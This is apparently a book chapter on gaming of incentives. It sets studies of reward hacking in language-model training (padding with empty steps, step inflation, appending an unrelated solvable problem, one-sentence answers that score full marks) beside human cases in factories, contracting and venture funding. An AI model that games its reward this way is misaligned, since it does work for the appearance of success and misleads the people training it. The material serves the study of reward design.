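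Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with language models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it for correct final results. In one version of the training, a process reward model (PRM) also scored every step between 0 and 1, and these scores counted towards the return as in the formula above. In the paper's training settings, a correct result was worth 5 and the step scores had a weight of 1, so six steps that each scored 0.9 were worth 5.4, more than a correct result.

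During training, the answers grew much longer and had many more steps, while the steps themselves shrank to a few words, then to single words and even emoji. One sample answer responds to a question about the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and so on. Its first five steps, with the PRM's scores, were:

- "Understand pattern." (0.98)
- "Find known numbers." (0.97)
- "Establish formula." (0.96)
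- "Plug numbers into formula." (0.94)
- "Solve." (0.93)

These read like headings for a solution, with no mathematics under them. Much later, the answer includes steps that consist of an emoji (0.20), "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The whole answer had a return of 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so under the paper's settings the answer must have at least 142 steps, even if its final result was correct.

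Those scores show two separate faults. The PRM was badly wrong about the early steps, which it gave nearly the highest possible score. It was roughly right about "nothing", since 0.13 means the step is probably bad. But 0.13 is still above zero, so writing "nothing" a hundred times would add 13 to the return. A more accurate PRM would fix the first fault but might not fix the second, because even small positive scores add up.

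The way Gao and colleagues labelled the PRM's training data may help explain the high scores. They had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times and labelled the latest step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. An empty step leaves the problem about as solvable as before, so it gets a "correct" label on any problem the larger model can usually solve. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie analysed a similar mistake, rewarding an action for the expected result after it rather than for the improvement it makes. A reward for improvement would give an empty step roughly zero.

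The padding also ruined the model's mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, its accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 24.90% |
| Success reward only | 30.58% |
| Success reward plus one learned score for the whole answer | 30.57% |
| Success reward plus a PRM score for every step | 11.16% |

The last figure comes from after the first of five passes through the training problems, because performance got much worse in later passes. After the first pass, the model was already solving fewer than half as many problems as it had before training.

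In the third row, the extra reward also came from a learned model, but it was given only once and made almost no difference either way. So adding a learned score to the reward wasn't enough to cause the collapse. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two learned models had different training labels, but it separates the possible causes better than comparing a PRM with a verifiable reward alone.

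The model has an incentive to pad here because the step rewards are added up and it can choose how many steps to write. The timing of the reward isn't to blame. As with the salesperson's $50 per sale, giving the total at the end would change neither the return nor the gain from writing another empty step.

Some obvious repairs didn't work reliably. When Gao and colleagues standardised the PRM's scores, accuracy held at 29.66% after two passes but fell to 12.36% after five. They also padded correct solutions, by repeating a step or adding nonsense at the end, to see which version different reward formulas would score higher. A fixed penalty for each step could still favour the padded version. The penalty has to be larger than the score of a filler step, and if filler scores 0.9, it would also wipe out nearly all the reward for useful steps. More successful methods keep the total from growing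 by capping each step's score (Clip), rewarding the difference between neighbouring steps (Delta) or scoring an answer only by its weakest step.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated the full collapse on only one small model, so their accuracy figures may not carry over to larger ones. But the incentive to pad comes from the reward formula, so it would also apply to a more capable model.

### When the reward is a share of correct steps

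Rewarding the proportion of steps that are correct doesn't always prevent padding, even though that proportion can't exceed 1 however many steps an answer has. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward still learned to add steps.

Their PRM is itself a language model. It writes a short explanation of whether each step is correct, gives a verdict on the step, and ends with a verdict on the whole answer. To create its training data without using known answers, they had another model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. They then used the PRM in several different reward formulas. In one of them, an answer in the required format received

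$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number that the PRM marked correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepted the whole answer and 0 otherwise.

If an answer has ten steps and two are wrong, the first term is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the model then splits the eight correct steps into 28 smaller ones without fixing either mistake, the share of correct steps rises to 28 out of 30, and the term rises to about 0.37.

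The training method can magnify this small gain. Like DeepSeek's, it divides the differences in reward among 16 answers by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the PRM accepts all 16 answers, each gets 0.6 from the second term, and their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps. After the division, a difference of a few hundredths can change the model as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does on another problem.

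The number of steps rose steadily during training, which Rahman and colleagues call step inflation. In one problem, the model had to find the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It took 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270. In the first three steps of the longer solution, the model said that it needed to understand the problem, that 17 was written in base $b$, and that 97 was too. Both solutions reached the correct answer, so the padding in this example only added length. But overall, this formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that the researchers tried with this PRM.

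A second formula, called selective advantage, was meant to avoid penalizing good steps for a bad answer. If an answer did worse than average for its group, training discouraged only the steps that the PRM marked incorrect. If it did better than average, training encouraged only the steps marked correct. This formula reached the highest accuracy of the four on three of the tests, at 44.0%. Without a penalty for extra steps, however, it produced even more step inflation. The PRM judged long answers poorly and marked few of their steps incorrect. Training under this formula does not discourage a failed answer if every step passes, so making a bad answer very long could protect it.

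The third formula led to the opposite behaviour. It came from earlier work by other researchers and divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the answer:

$$r_k = \frac{c_k}{K}$$

where $c_k$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, and $K$ is the number of steps. This looks neutral, because the rewards in a fully correct answer add up to 1 whether it has one step or forty. But the method then standardises each step's reward, subtracting the mean over all the steps in all the answers to the problem and dividing by their standard deviation. Each step finally gets credit for its own standardised reward plus those of the steps after it.

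Suppose two answers are both correct, one written as a single step and the other as four. The single step has a reward of 1, and each of the four has a reward of 0.25. The mean over the five steps is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the single step gets (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2 and each of the others gets (0.25 − 0.4)/0.3 = −0.5. A step's credit is the sum of its own value and those of the steps after it, so the first step of the longer answer gets −2, even though it is correct.

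This credit made up only 20% of the total, and the verdict on the whole answer made up the other 80%. But when two answers got the same verdict, only this credit could make their totals differ. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model learned to pack its whole solution into one step. The PRM still processed that step as if it were several, but it usually marked the first part correct, so the single step earned full credit.

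All these formulas let the model determine where one step ends and the next begins, so it can split one step into three, or merge ten into one, without changing its reasoning. In Medicare's case, an agency had to send someone to a patient's home to add a visit to the count.

### Padding an answer that gets a single score

Rahman and colleagues' remaining formula did not reward steps separately. It used only the PRM's final judgment of the whole answer, so it was an outcome reward set by a learned model. In early runs, the model being trained gamed this reward by padding too. After failing to solve the given problem, it added an unrelated one that it could solve, and the PRM judged that one instead. One answer gave 2.5 where the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received full marks. Training rewards rose to the maximum while accuracy on test problems fell almost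 to zero.

The same thing happened, more slowly, with a reward model that judged only the final answer. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by accepting only answers with a single marked result and nothing after it. When they instead used a simpler outcome reward, for agreeing with the most common of 16 answers, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

With the format rule in place, the model trained on the verdict-only reward averaged 47.4% over six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on a verifiable reward that checked the final answer against the known one. The judge was a PRM, but it gave the reward once, at the end, and the model couldn't raise it simply by adding more correct steps. The result supports having a judge read the steps before deciding on the whole answer, which is different from rewarding each step.

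The size of the advantage is less certain than the averages suggest. Two of the six sets are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and on both the PRM-trained model solved only one more problem than the other model. When Rahman and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, the PRM-trained model led by more, 26.7% to 22.7% on the 2024 competition and 22.7% to 15.8% on the 2025 one.

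## Doing each step worse than it looks

A payroll firm that earns a fee per report can deliver exactly the ten reports the city ordered and still game the fee by saving time on each one, for instance by not checking the figures. This is called quality shading. The number of steps is correct, but it overstates how much they are worth. The careless steps in the 10-hour example were also quality shading.

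Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts that workers will skimp on quality when quantity and quality compete for their effort and the payer rewards quantity but can't see quality. This is hard to test because a researcher has to measure the quality that the employer can't see, and keep the workers from finding out.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) hired inspectors to check factory workers' output without the workers' knowledge. Their two working papers with the same title (2013, 2015) give the full design and figures.

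The experiment involved 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province, who did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock modules. Managers recorded how many units each worker finished. But they inspected at most 5% of the units and kept no record of who had made which, so a worker who rushed ran almost no risk. The hired inspectors checked every unit, either in a separate room or after hours, and noted whose work it was. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

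Each session typically took three days. On the first day, everyone worked for their usual pay. On the second, half of the workers, chosen at random, could earn a bonus, while the others got only a thank-you letter. On the third, the two groups swapped. The bonus paid a fixed rate for each unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. In one clock factory, the target was 700 units an hour, and workers earned 0.2 yuan for each unit beyond it. Bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay.

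Output and the defect rate both rose on the bonus day, but the two working papers report different increases because they compare that day with different days. Hong and colleagues calculated in 2013 that output rose by 25.6% and the defect rate by 61.3% compared with the first day. In 2015, Hong and colleagues emphasised the comparison with the day of the letter, which gives increases of 16.2% and 72.4%. The second comparison better isolates the effect of the money, since the letter alone raised output by 9.4%.

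The letter didn't significantly change the defect rate in the same analysis. Workers could evidently produce somewhat more without making more mistakes, so speed alone probably doesn't explain the extra defects on the bonus day. Unlike the letter, the bonus gave workers a reason to move effort from care to speed.

The percentages for defects need some caution. They are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases: a difference of 0.724 means that the rate slightly more than doubled. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects at all, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record first. Their conclusions didn't depend on the size of that number, but the plain averages are easier to interpret. The defect rate here is the number of defects as a share of all the defects that a worker could have made:

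| | Usual pay | Letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers on an hourly wage (64)** | | | |
| Units per hour | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| Defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Hours in which the worker met the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| **Workers on a piece rate (62)** | | | |
| Units per hour | 568.1 | 575.5 | 594.7 |
| Defect rate | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |
| Hours in which the worker met the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

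The two groups did different jobs, so their levels aren't comparable, but the changes within each group are informative. Among the hourly workers, the bonus raised output by about 28 units an hour more than the letter did. If each unit could have only one defect, those 28 units came with one or two additional defects. Some units could have several, so the true number was higher. Hong and colleagues found that output still rose after they subtracted the defects. Whether a factory would gain from such a bonus depends on the cost of a defect, which may be far higher for a badly assembled alarm than for a badly packed clock.

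### Workers who already earned a piece rate

Nearly all of the effect came from the hourly workers. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised their output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. The piece-rate workers produced only 3.7% more, and their defect rate didn't change significantly.

Hong and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the multitask model. A bonus for output makes a worker speed up until the extra pay for going any faster is no longer worth the effort. Working faster makes it more tiring to be careful, so the worker takes less care. How much care falls depends on how fast the worker was already going, because each further increase in speed takes more effort than the last.

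Suppose we measure speed as the amount beyond what a worker would choose for a flat wage. Leaving care aside, suppose also that the pay a worker needs per unit of extra speed equals the square of their current speed. A bonus of 1 then moves an hourly worker from speed 0 to 1. A worker who already earns a piece rate of 4 works at speed 2, and the same bonus raises that only to √5, or about 2.24. Because the piece-rate worker gains so little speed, they have less reason to give up care.

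If this explanation is right, the steady defect rate among piece-rate workers doesn't show that they were careful. In the model, a piece rate reduces care as soon as the employer introduces it. These workers would have traded care for speed long before the inspectors arrived, and the experiment could measure only the further effect of the bonus.

The data allow other explanations, though. The researchers assigned the bonus at random but not the base pay. Three of the firms paid by the hour and two by the piece, depending on their main products. Piece-rate workers also missed the target in about 70% of their bonus hours, and a worker with no hope of reaching a target has no reason to rush. The model assumes that the bonus is generous enough for the worker to beat the target. The hourly workers did so in most hours, but the piece-rate workers did not.

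The estimate for piece-rate workers is also too imprecise to rule out either a sizeable fall in defects or a rise larger than the one among hourly workers. Hong and colleagues found that 1% more output went with a 1.7% higher defect rate for hourly workers and a 3.8% higher rate for piece-rate workers, although the second figure wasn't statistically significant. Piece-rate workers may have faced an equally steep trade-off between output and quality, but the bonus changed their output too little to reveal it.

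The wording of the conclusion changed accordingly, and the later wording fits the evidence better. The 2013 summary by Hong and colleagues said the piece-rate workers' output rose "without affecting quality". A 2017 working paper by Hong, Hossain and colleagues called these workers' trade-off "statistically insignificant", and the article published in 2018 similarly described the effect as significant only for workers on a flat wage.

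### When the employer can trace a bad job

Most earlier studies had found that piece rates reduced quality little or not at all. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because employers in those studies could usually see the quality, even when they didn't pay for it. A worker whose boss can see bad work has a reputation to protect, but managers at the five firms were unlikely to notice a rushed job or know who had done it. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, Hossain and List used tasks whose quality managers could observe, and a bonus for quantity did not measurably reduce quality.

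Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor with referees at an economics journal. When the journal paid referees for meeting a deadline, they sent their reports sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors got slightly shorter.

The best-known workplace study of piece rates is about Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from an hourly wage to about $20 per window, and guaranteed roughly $11 an hour to anyone whose piece-rate earnings fell short. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and that profits also rose.

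The working paper, Lazear (1996), puts the gain at 36%. Much of the gap is probably arithmetic, since 36% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a rise of about 43%. The working paper's breakdown of the gain is more useful. Safelite introduced the new pay gradually, so Lazear could compare the same installers before and after the switch. They fitted about 20% more windows each. The rest of the gain came mainly from better installers joining or staying, and partly from the order in which Safelite switched workers over.

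Installers paid per window have a reason to rush. But a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and Safelite knew who had fitted it. Lazear describes a rule that required the installer to fit a replacement unpaid, and pay for the new glass, before taking on more paid jobs.

Suppose a careful installation takes two hours, a rushed one takes an hour and a half, and both earn $20. At the careful installer's rate of $10 an hour, rushing saves time worth $5. With no penalty for breakages, rushing always pays. If the installer has to spend two unpaid hours, worth $20, redoing a broken windshield, rushing still pays as long as it raises the chance of a breakage by less than 25 percentage points. If the installer must also pay $100 for the glass, the limit drops to about 4 points, so most of the deterrent in this example comes from charging for the glass.

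Safelite also relied on pressure from colleagues to discourage poor work. When a customer complained, the company gave the repair to a randomly chosen worker in the same shop, who did it without pay. Everyone knew who had made the mistake, and someone who caused too many of these repairs came under pressure to improve or leave.

Lazear's 1996 account explains why the rule should work but doesn't compare defect rates before and after the change in pay. So it gives much stronger evidence that piece rates raised output than that the rule preserved quality. Lazear also acknowledges that the case is a favourable one, because output was easy to count and the company could detect bad work and trace it to a person.

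Some kinds of quality are harder to trace. *The High Quality of Piece Rate* (Hejazi, Silverman and Perekoppi) compared technicians at a large home services firm. Those on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. A firm that looked only at defects would have concluded that its piece rates did no harm. The lower satisfaction resembles the neglected courtesy in Holmström and Milgrom's home remodelling example.

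Many manufacturers have abandoned piece rates. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010), in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, attribute the decline to firms making a wider variety of products and meeting stricter standards of quality and delivery. The multitask model would predict this, since a count of pieces misses more of what such a firm needs from its workers.

### Steps that only sound right

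In AI training, a process reward model (PRM) serves as the payer's measure. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a policy would game a PRM's scores if they were its only reward. The researchers trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. They tracked how many of its final answers were right but did not reward it for them.

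They did this twice, with two openly available PRMs that judge steps differently. The one from Skywork estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the reward for an answer was the score of its last step. The one from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, looks for the first mistake, so the reward was the lowest score of any step:

$$R_{\text{Skywork}} = r_n \qquad\qquad R_{\text{Qwen}} = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

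Neither formula adds up the scores, so the model couldn't earn more reward just by adding acceptable steps, the way Gao and colleagues' model did. Both formulas reduce an answer to a single number. The experiment therefore tests whether a PRM scores steps accurately enough to train on, and has little to do with when the reward arrives.

In both runs the reward rose and the mathematics didn't improve:

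| PRM that set the reward | Reward | Accuracy on the training problems | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (1.5 billion parameters) | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen (7 billion parameters) | 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence with no mathematics |

Tiwari and colleagues combine their two runs when they report rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. The runs are worth separating because the model found a different weakness in each PRM.

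With the Qwen PRM, the model ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so it gets full marks. An answer's reward is the score of its weakest step, so adding any real mathematics could only lower it. Gao and colleagues had found that this scoring method helped to prevent padding, but their model was also rewarded for correct results, which an empty answer doesn't contain. Without that second reward, the method gives the model an incentive to write almost nothing.

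The model trained with the Skywork PRM wrote long, sophisticated-looking solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the higher reward came from how the solutions were worded, Tiwari and colleagues gave the model problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't trained on, and had its answers rephrased with the mathematics unchanged. If the PRM was rewarding the mathematics, the new wording shouldn't change the reward.

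Before training, the model's answers scored 0.246 on average. After training they scored 0.641, but rephrasing them lowered the average to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style. The 43% applies only to the Skywork run.

The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning. It remained after rephrasing, but a solution can have plausible mathematical content and still be wrong, and accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. Rephrasing might also slightly lower any answer's score. The researchers could have checked this by rephrasing the untrained model's answers too, but they compared only the three averages above.

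A separate set of tests suggests that rephrasing alone has little effect. Tiwari and colleagues took existing solutions, made one kind of change to each, and measured how the PRM's score moved. They used the Qwen PRM again and a larger Skywork one, with 7 billion parameters. A good PRM should ignore the first two changes below and give a much lower score after the other three:

| Change to the problem or solution | Average change in score, Qwen | Average change in score, Skywork |
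|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Another test paired each solution with an unrelated question. The paper's text contradicts its table of averages on which PRM did worse in this test.

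Both PRMs passed the style tests. Rephrasing an ordinary solution moved the larger Skywork PRM's score by 0.02 on average, while rephrasing the trained model's answers moved the smaller one's by 0.169. The PRMs' different sizes may explain part of the gap. But training also favors wording that the PRM overrates, and ordinary solutions may contain very little of it. As in Baker's analysis, a score's past correlation with quality is not enough to make it a good reward, so a test on existing solutions can miss a bias that training will expose.

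The false assumptions show a more basic weakness. Inserting one lowered a solution's score by only 0.15 on average with the Skywork PRM, so a policy could make unjustified claims and lose little reward. The Qwen PRM penalised them heavily on average but still missed many. Removing the question also hardly changed the Qwen PRM's scores, which may help explain why a sentence that would fit any question could score so well.

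These training runs were a harsh test because AIME problems are very hard for a model this small. Its 3–4% accuracy is about one problem in the competition's 30. The model had almost no chance of earning a high score through correct solutions, but it could easily improve its wording. A stronger model on easier problems might have improved its mathematics as well as its style. The paper also recommends combining a PRM with a check on the final answer. So the experiment shows that these PRMs can't safely be the only reward for such a model, but it doesn't show how much shading would remain in a more typical setup.

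### Saving effort and following the score

The factory workers and the language model both did worse work while their measured performance improved. They did so for different reasons, which affects how well remedies for one would work on the other.

A worker lowers quality to save effort. Care takes time, and an hourly worker in Fujian could use that time to make more units. A language model has no effort to save. In the Skywork run, it wrote elaborate solutions, which take at least as much writing as simple ones. Reinforcement learning made high-scoring outputs more likely, and the PRM overrated a certain kind of writing. The empty answers in the Qwen run have the same cause, even though they look like laziness, because the PRM gave them the highest score.

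Workers also take some care without being rewarded for it. Holmström and Milgrom assume this, and even on the bonus day the hourly workers made only about 3% of the mistakes they could have made. The bonus lasted one day, and the workers knew that quality mattered to the factory. A model starts with whatever habits its earlier training gave it, and each round of training can weaken them further. That may be why shading was a modest problem in the factories but a total one in the Qwen run.

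Economists usually advise weakening an incentive when the measure behind it is poor. This may have no effect on a policy trained as Tiwari and colleagues trained theirs. Their method, like DeepSeek's, divides by the spread of the rewards when computing advantages. If the PRM's score is the only reward, cutting it to a tenth also cuts the spread to a tenth, so the advantages stay the same. A smaller weight helps only if there is another reward to outweigh the score.

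Safelite's rule doesn't transfer directly either. Installers dislike working unpaid and paying for new glass, but having to redo an answer is no penalty for a model. The designer would have to subtract from the reward for a bad step, which requires knowing that the step was bad. That is harder than noticing a broken windshield, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which step was at fault.

The factories' problem was that managers checked no more than 5% of the units and couldn't tell who had made them. Checking every unit and recording its maker would have exposed the extra defects, as the hired inspectors showed. A PRM already checks every step, and we always know which model wrote it. Its scores go wrong because it misjudges the steps, so more checking by the same PRM would repeat its mistakes.

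## Collecting early rewards without finishing the work

A payroll firm could do its early stages honestly and well and still leave the city without a payroll system. Suppose the city pays $1 million in three milestone payments, and the firm expects to spend $900,000:

| Milestone | Payment | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Approved design | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Employee records transferred | $400,000 | $300,000 |
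| Working system | $200,000 | $400,000 |

After two milestones the firm has received $800,000 and spent $500,000. Finishing would cost another $400,000 and bring in only $200,000, so the firm does better to stop if it can keep what it has been paid. If the city had offered $200,000, $300,000 and $500,000 for the same milestones, finishing would bring in $100,000 more than it cost. The total price is the same in both cases, but the firm's decision depends on whether the remaining payments exceed the remaining costs.

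Early rewards can also misdirect work even when the firm doesn't abandon it. A design that copies the old system's record format might help the firm reach the first two milestones, by winning approval sooner and making the transfer easy, but turn out to be useless for the third, building the new system.

### Front-loaded bids for road work

US highway agencies mostly use unit-price contracts. The agency lists the items of work and estimates the quantity of each, bidders set a unit price for every item, and the lowest total usually wins. A bidder can therefore charge more for early items and less for late ones without changing its total. This practice, called front-loading, gets the contractor paid before it has done work of the same value.

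Suppose the early items on a job are worth $400,000 and the late ones $600,000, but a firm bids $500,000 for each group. If the late payments come ten months after the early ones, the firm collects $100,000 ten months sooner. That saves it about $10,000 in interest if it borrows at 12% a year, or about $3,300 if it borrows at 4%.

Firms that find credit expensive should therefore front-load more. In highway construction, Marion and Rosa (2025), in *A Bid Strategy for Earlier Payment*, found that small contractors, infrequent bidders and Disadvantaged Business Enterprises (a category of firms that US agencies try to include in public contracts) front-loaded more than others. They interpret this as a stronger preference for early payment, and use a bidding model to show how that preference can affect procurement. It might, for instance, affect who wins. In the example, waiting for the rest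 of the money costs the first firm three times as much as the second, so with equal building costs the first firm would need a higher total price to break even.

A small firm may front-load to pay its crews and still do exactly the work the agency ordered, in which case the agency loses only some interest. The risk of unfinished work arises when the late items bring in less than they cost the firm. In the example, that would already be true if the late work cost more than $500,000. Marion and Rosa's result indicates which firms value early payment most, but it doesn't show that those firms leave more roads unfinished.

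It is also hard to identify front-loading from prices alone. Shrestha and Paliwal (2026), in *Evaluation of Unbalanced Bidding on Highway Projects*, compared the lowest bids on 52 Texas resurfacing projects with the engineers' estimates for five common items:

| Item, in order of work | Average difference from estimate | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | +67.7% | +35.7% |
| Pavement repair | −15.6% | −28.0% |
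| Tack coat (binds new asphalt to old) | −39.7% | −46.1% |
| Asphalt overlay | +2.3% | −22.5% |
| Pavement markings | +8.3% | +1.0% |

The high price of the first item, traffic control, is consistent with front-loading, and it differed significantly from each of the others. But a contractor who wanted to move money forward would also have underpriced the last items, such as pavement markings, and bids for those were slightly above the estimates. Traffic control is also a lump sum that agencies have no systematic way to estimate, so their estimates may have been too low. Shrestha and Paliwal concluded that they had too little evidence to show a systematic pattern, though they cite earlier studies of 70 public works projects in Clark County and of Swedish road contracts that found prices skewed towards early work.

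### When payments run ahead of the work

Unlike unit-price bids, the Pentagon's milestone payments have a safeguard: an official must approve the value of each milestone. The DoD Inspector General's audit *Award and Administration of Performance-Based Payments in DoD Contracts* (2013) found that officials often gave this approval without proper checks. The auditors examined 60 payment schedules from contracts worth $13.2 billion and judged 1,807 of the 2,356 payment events (77%) inappropriate. For 44 schedules, officials hadn't established whether the payments fairly reflected the work involved, and 33 schedules didn't clearly define what counted as completing an event.

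Another 23 schedules didn't label events as severable or cumulative, though some of these may have had the other faults too. A contractor can collect for a severable event on its own, but for a cumulative one only after completing the events it depends on. Without that label, a contractor might claim payment for an easy event while a harder, earlier one was still unfinished.

According to the auditors, officials hadn't adequately reviewed the schedules that contractors gave them, and hadn't used spending records or other independent data to set the values. The department therefore risked making $11.4 billion in advance payments, and might have paid in full for incomplete work. The auditors' cost estimate was far smaller, at up to $28.8 million in unnecessary carrying costs on $7.5 billion of payments. Neither figure measures losses from contractors who took the money and quit, and the government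 can reclaim these payments after a default.

Birulin and Izmalkov (2013), in *On Cost Overruns in Procurement*, modelled what happens when a contractor can keep an advance and walk away. Firms bid for a fixed-price job, and the winner receives a share $r$ of the price $\beta$ at the start and the rest on completion. The firm first invests $c$. Then, with probability $p$, an extra cost $Z$ appears. The firm can pay it and finish, or quit and leave the buyer to complete the job at a higher cost, $X$. A firm with enough cash finishes only if

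$$(1-r)\beta \geq Z$$

because the advance is already in its pocket.

Suppose the initial investment is 100, there is a 20% chance of an extra cost of 50, and the buyer would have to spend 80 to finish an abandoned job. Evenly matched firms compete until they expect no profit. If the buyer pays only on completion, a firm with plenty of cash always finishes, so it bids its average cost, 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 110. If the buyer pays everything in advance, the firm quits whenever the extra cost appears, so it bids only 100. The buyer's average cost is then 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 116.

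Paying only on completion works less well when firms are short of cash. A firm that starts with 120 would have 20 left after its initial investment, so it couldn't cover an extra cost of 50, even though the final payment would more than repay it. Such a firm gets paid only 80% of the time, so it bids 125 to break even. A 30% advance on a price of 110 solves this problem by giving the firm 33 up front. The firm then has 53 in cash, enough to cover the extra cost, and the 77 due on completion gives it a reason to do so.

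| Firm's cash | Share paid in advance | Bid | If the extra cost appears | Buyer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | None | 110 | Firm finishes | 110 |
| Plenty | All | 100 | Firm quits | 116 |
| 120 | None | 125 | Firm can't finish | 116 |
| 120 | 30% | 110 | Firm finishes | 110 |

In the full model, where firms differ in their costs and cash, Birulin and Izmalkov prove that the buyer should pay everything on completion if firms have unlimited budgets. If budgets are limited, the best advance is more than zero but less than half the price. They report that the pattern is the same when the buyer can pay to enforce the contract.

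The problem they describe is real. They cite figures showing that more than 80,000 US contractors filed for bankruptcy between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects with liabilities of over $21 billion, although the figures don't show how many had taken advances. The model's argument for an advance depends on the firm running out of cash, so it doesn't carry over to AI training.

### Dressing up a project to win the next round

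Venture capitalists usually fund risky young companies in stages too. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* explains that an intermediate milestone, such as a prototype, lets the investor learn about a project at lower cost and then choose whether to end it. An entrepreneur who reaches the milestone gets another round of funding.

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, used a model to show that an investor's option to end a project creates its own incentive to game. The investor decides whether to continue based on the project's short-term performance. The entrepreneur wants to continue, and can make the short-term results look better than the project's prospects justify. This window dressing makes the investor less likely to shut the project down. It also makes the milestone less useful for its original purpose of showing the investor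 which projects to shut down.

For example, a software company might sign up customers at a loss just before a funding decision. The customer count would be accurate, but like the payroll firms' page counts, it would become a poor guide to progress once money depended on it.

Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor can exchange for part of the company. Window dressing still makes a shutdown less likely, but it also makes the investor more likely to exchange the loan for shares. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt* shows that this exchange lowers the entrepreneur's profits. The remedy works even if the investor doesn't detect the manipulation. By contrast, an earlier version of the paper, Cornelli and Yosha (1997), found that an entrepreneur funded by a plain mixture of debt and shares would always manipulate the signal.

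Drug development offers some evidence from real projects. A new drug normally goes through a Phase I trial, which mainly tests safety and dosage, then a Phase II trial, which looks for signs that it works, and then a large Phase III trial. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared established drug companies with smaller ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug, using a sample of 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002.

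The smaller firms were more likely than the established firms to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of those candidates went on to Phase III or won approval. Better drugs could explain why more candidates passed Phase I, but those drugs should also have done well in Phase II. If the smaller firms had worse drugs and applied the same standard as the established firms, fewer candidates should have passed. These results together suggest that the smaller firms applied a lower standard for continuing.

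Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to managers who don't want to abandon their only viable drug. Managers of established firms, with several products in development, were more willing to drop weak ones. The pattern was also stronger among small firms with large cash reserves. If managers were mainly advancing weak drugs to impress investors and secure the next payment, the pattern should have been strongest among firms that were running out of money. The study is therefore better evidence that managers continue doomed projects while they have the money than that they make those projects look promising to raise more. In either case, shareholders could learn less from a small firm's drug reaching Phase II than from an established firm's drug doing so.

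### Paying on the worker's own word

A buyer who can't observe a milestone may have to ask the contractor whether it has been reached. False answers seem to be common. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports. Green and Taylor use a model to show that such reports can still be useful if the buyer is careful about how to reward them.

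They begin with a project that needs one breakthrough. The buyer covers the running costs, and the worker can either work honestly or secretly divert funds worth $\phi$ per month. Honest work produces a breakthrough at an average rate of $\lambda$ per month, and diverting funds produces none. The buyer sets a deadline $T$ and pays for a breakthrough at time $\tau$ according to

$$R(\tau) = \phi\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} + T - \tau\right)$$

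Suppose the worker could divert $10,000 a month, and honest work has roughly a 10% chance of success each month. The worker then earns $100,000 for a breakthrough right at the deadline, because a 10% chance of $100,000 makes up for the $10,000 the worker could have diverted that month. For a breakthrough 12 months earlier, the worker earns $220,000. The additional $120,000 makes up for what the worker could have diverted over those 12 months if the project had continued.

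Now suppose the project needs two breakthroughs, and only the worker can see the first. With a single final deadline, a worker who has made no progress eventually gives up. The chance of making both breakthroughs in the remaining time $\Delta$ is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}(1 + \lambda\Delta)$$

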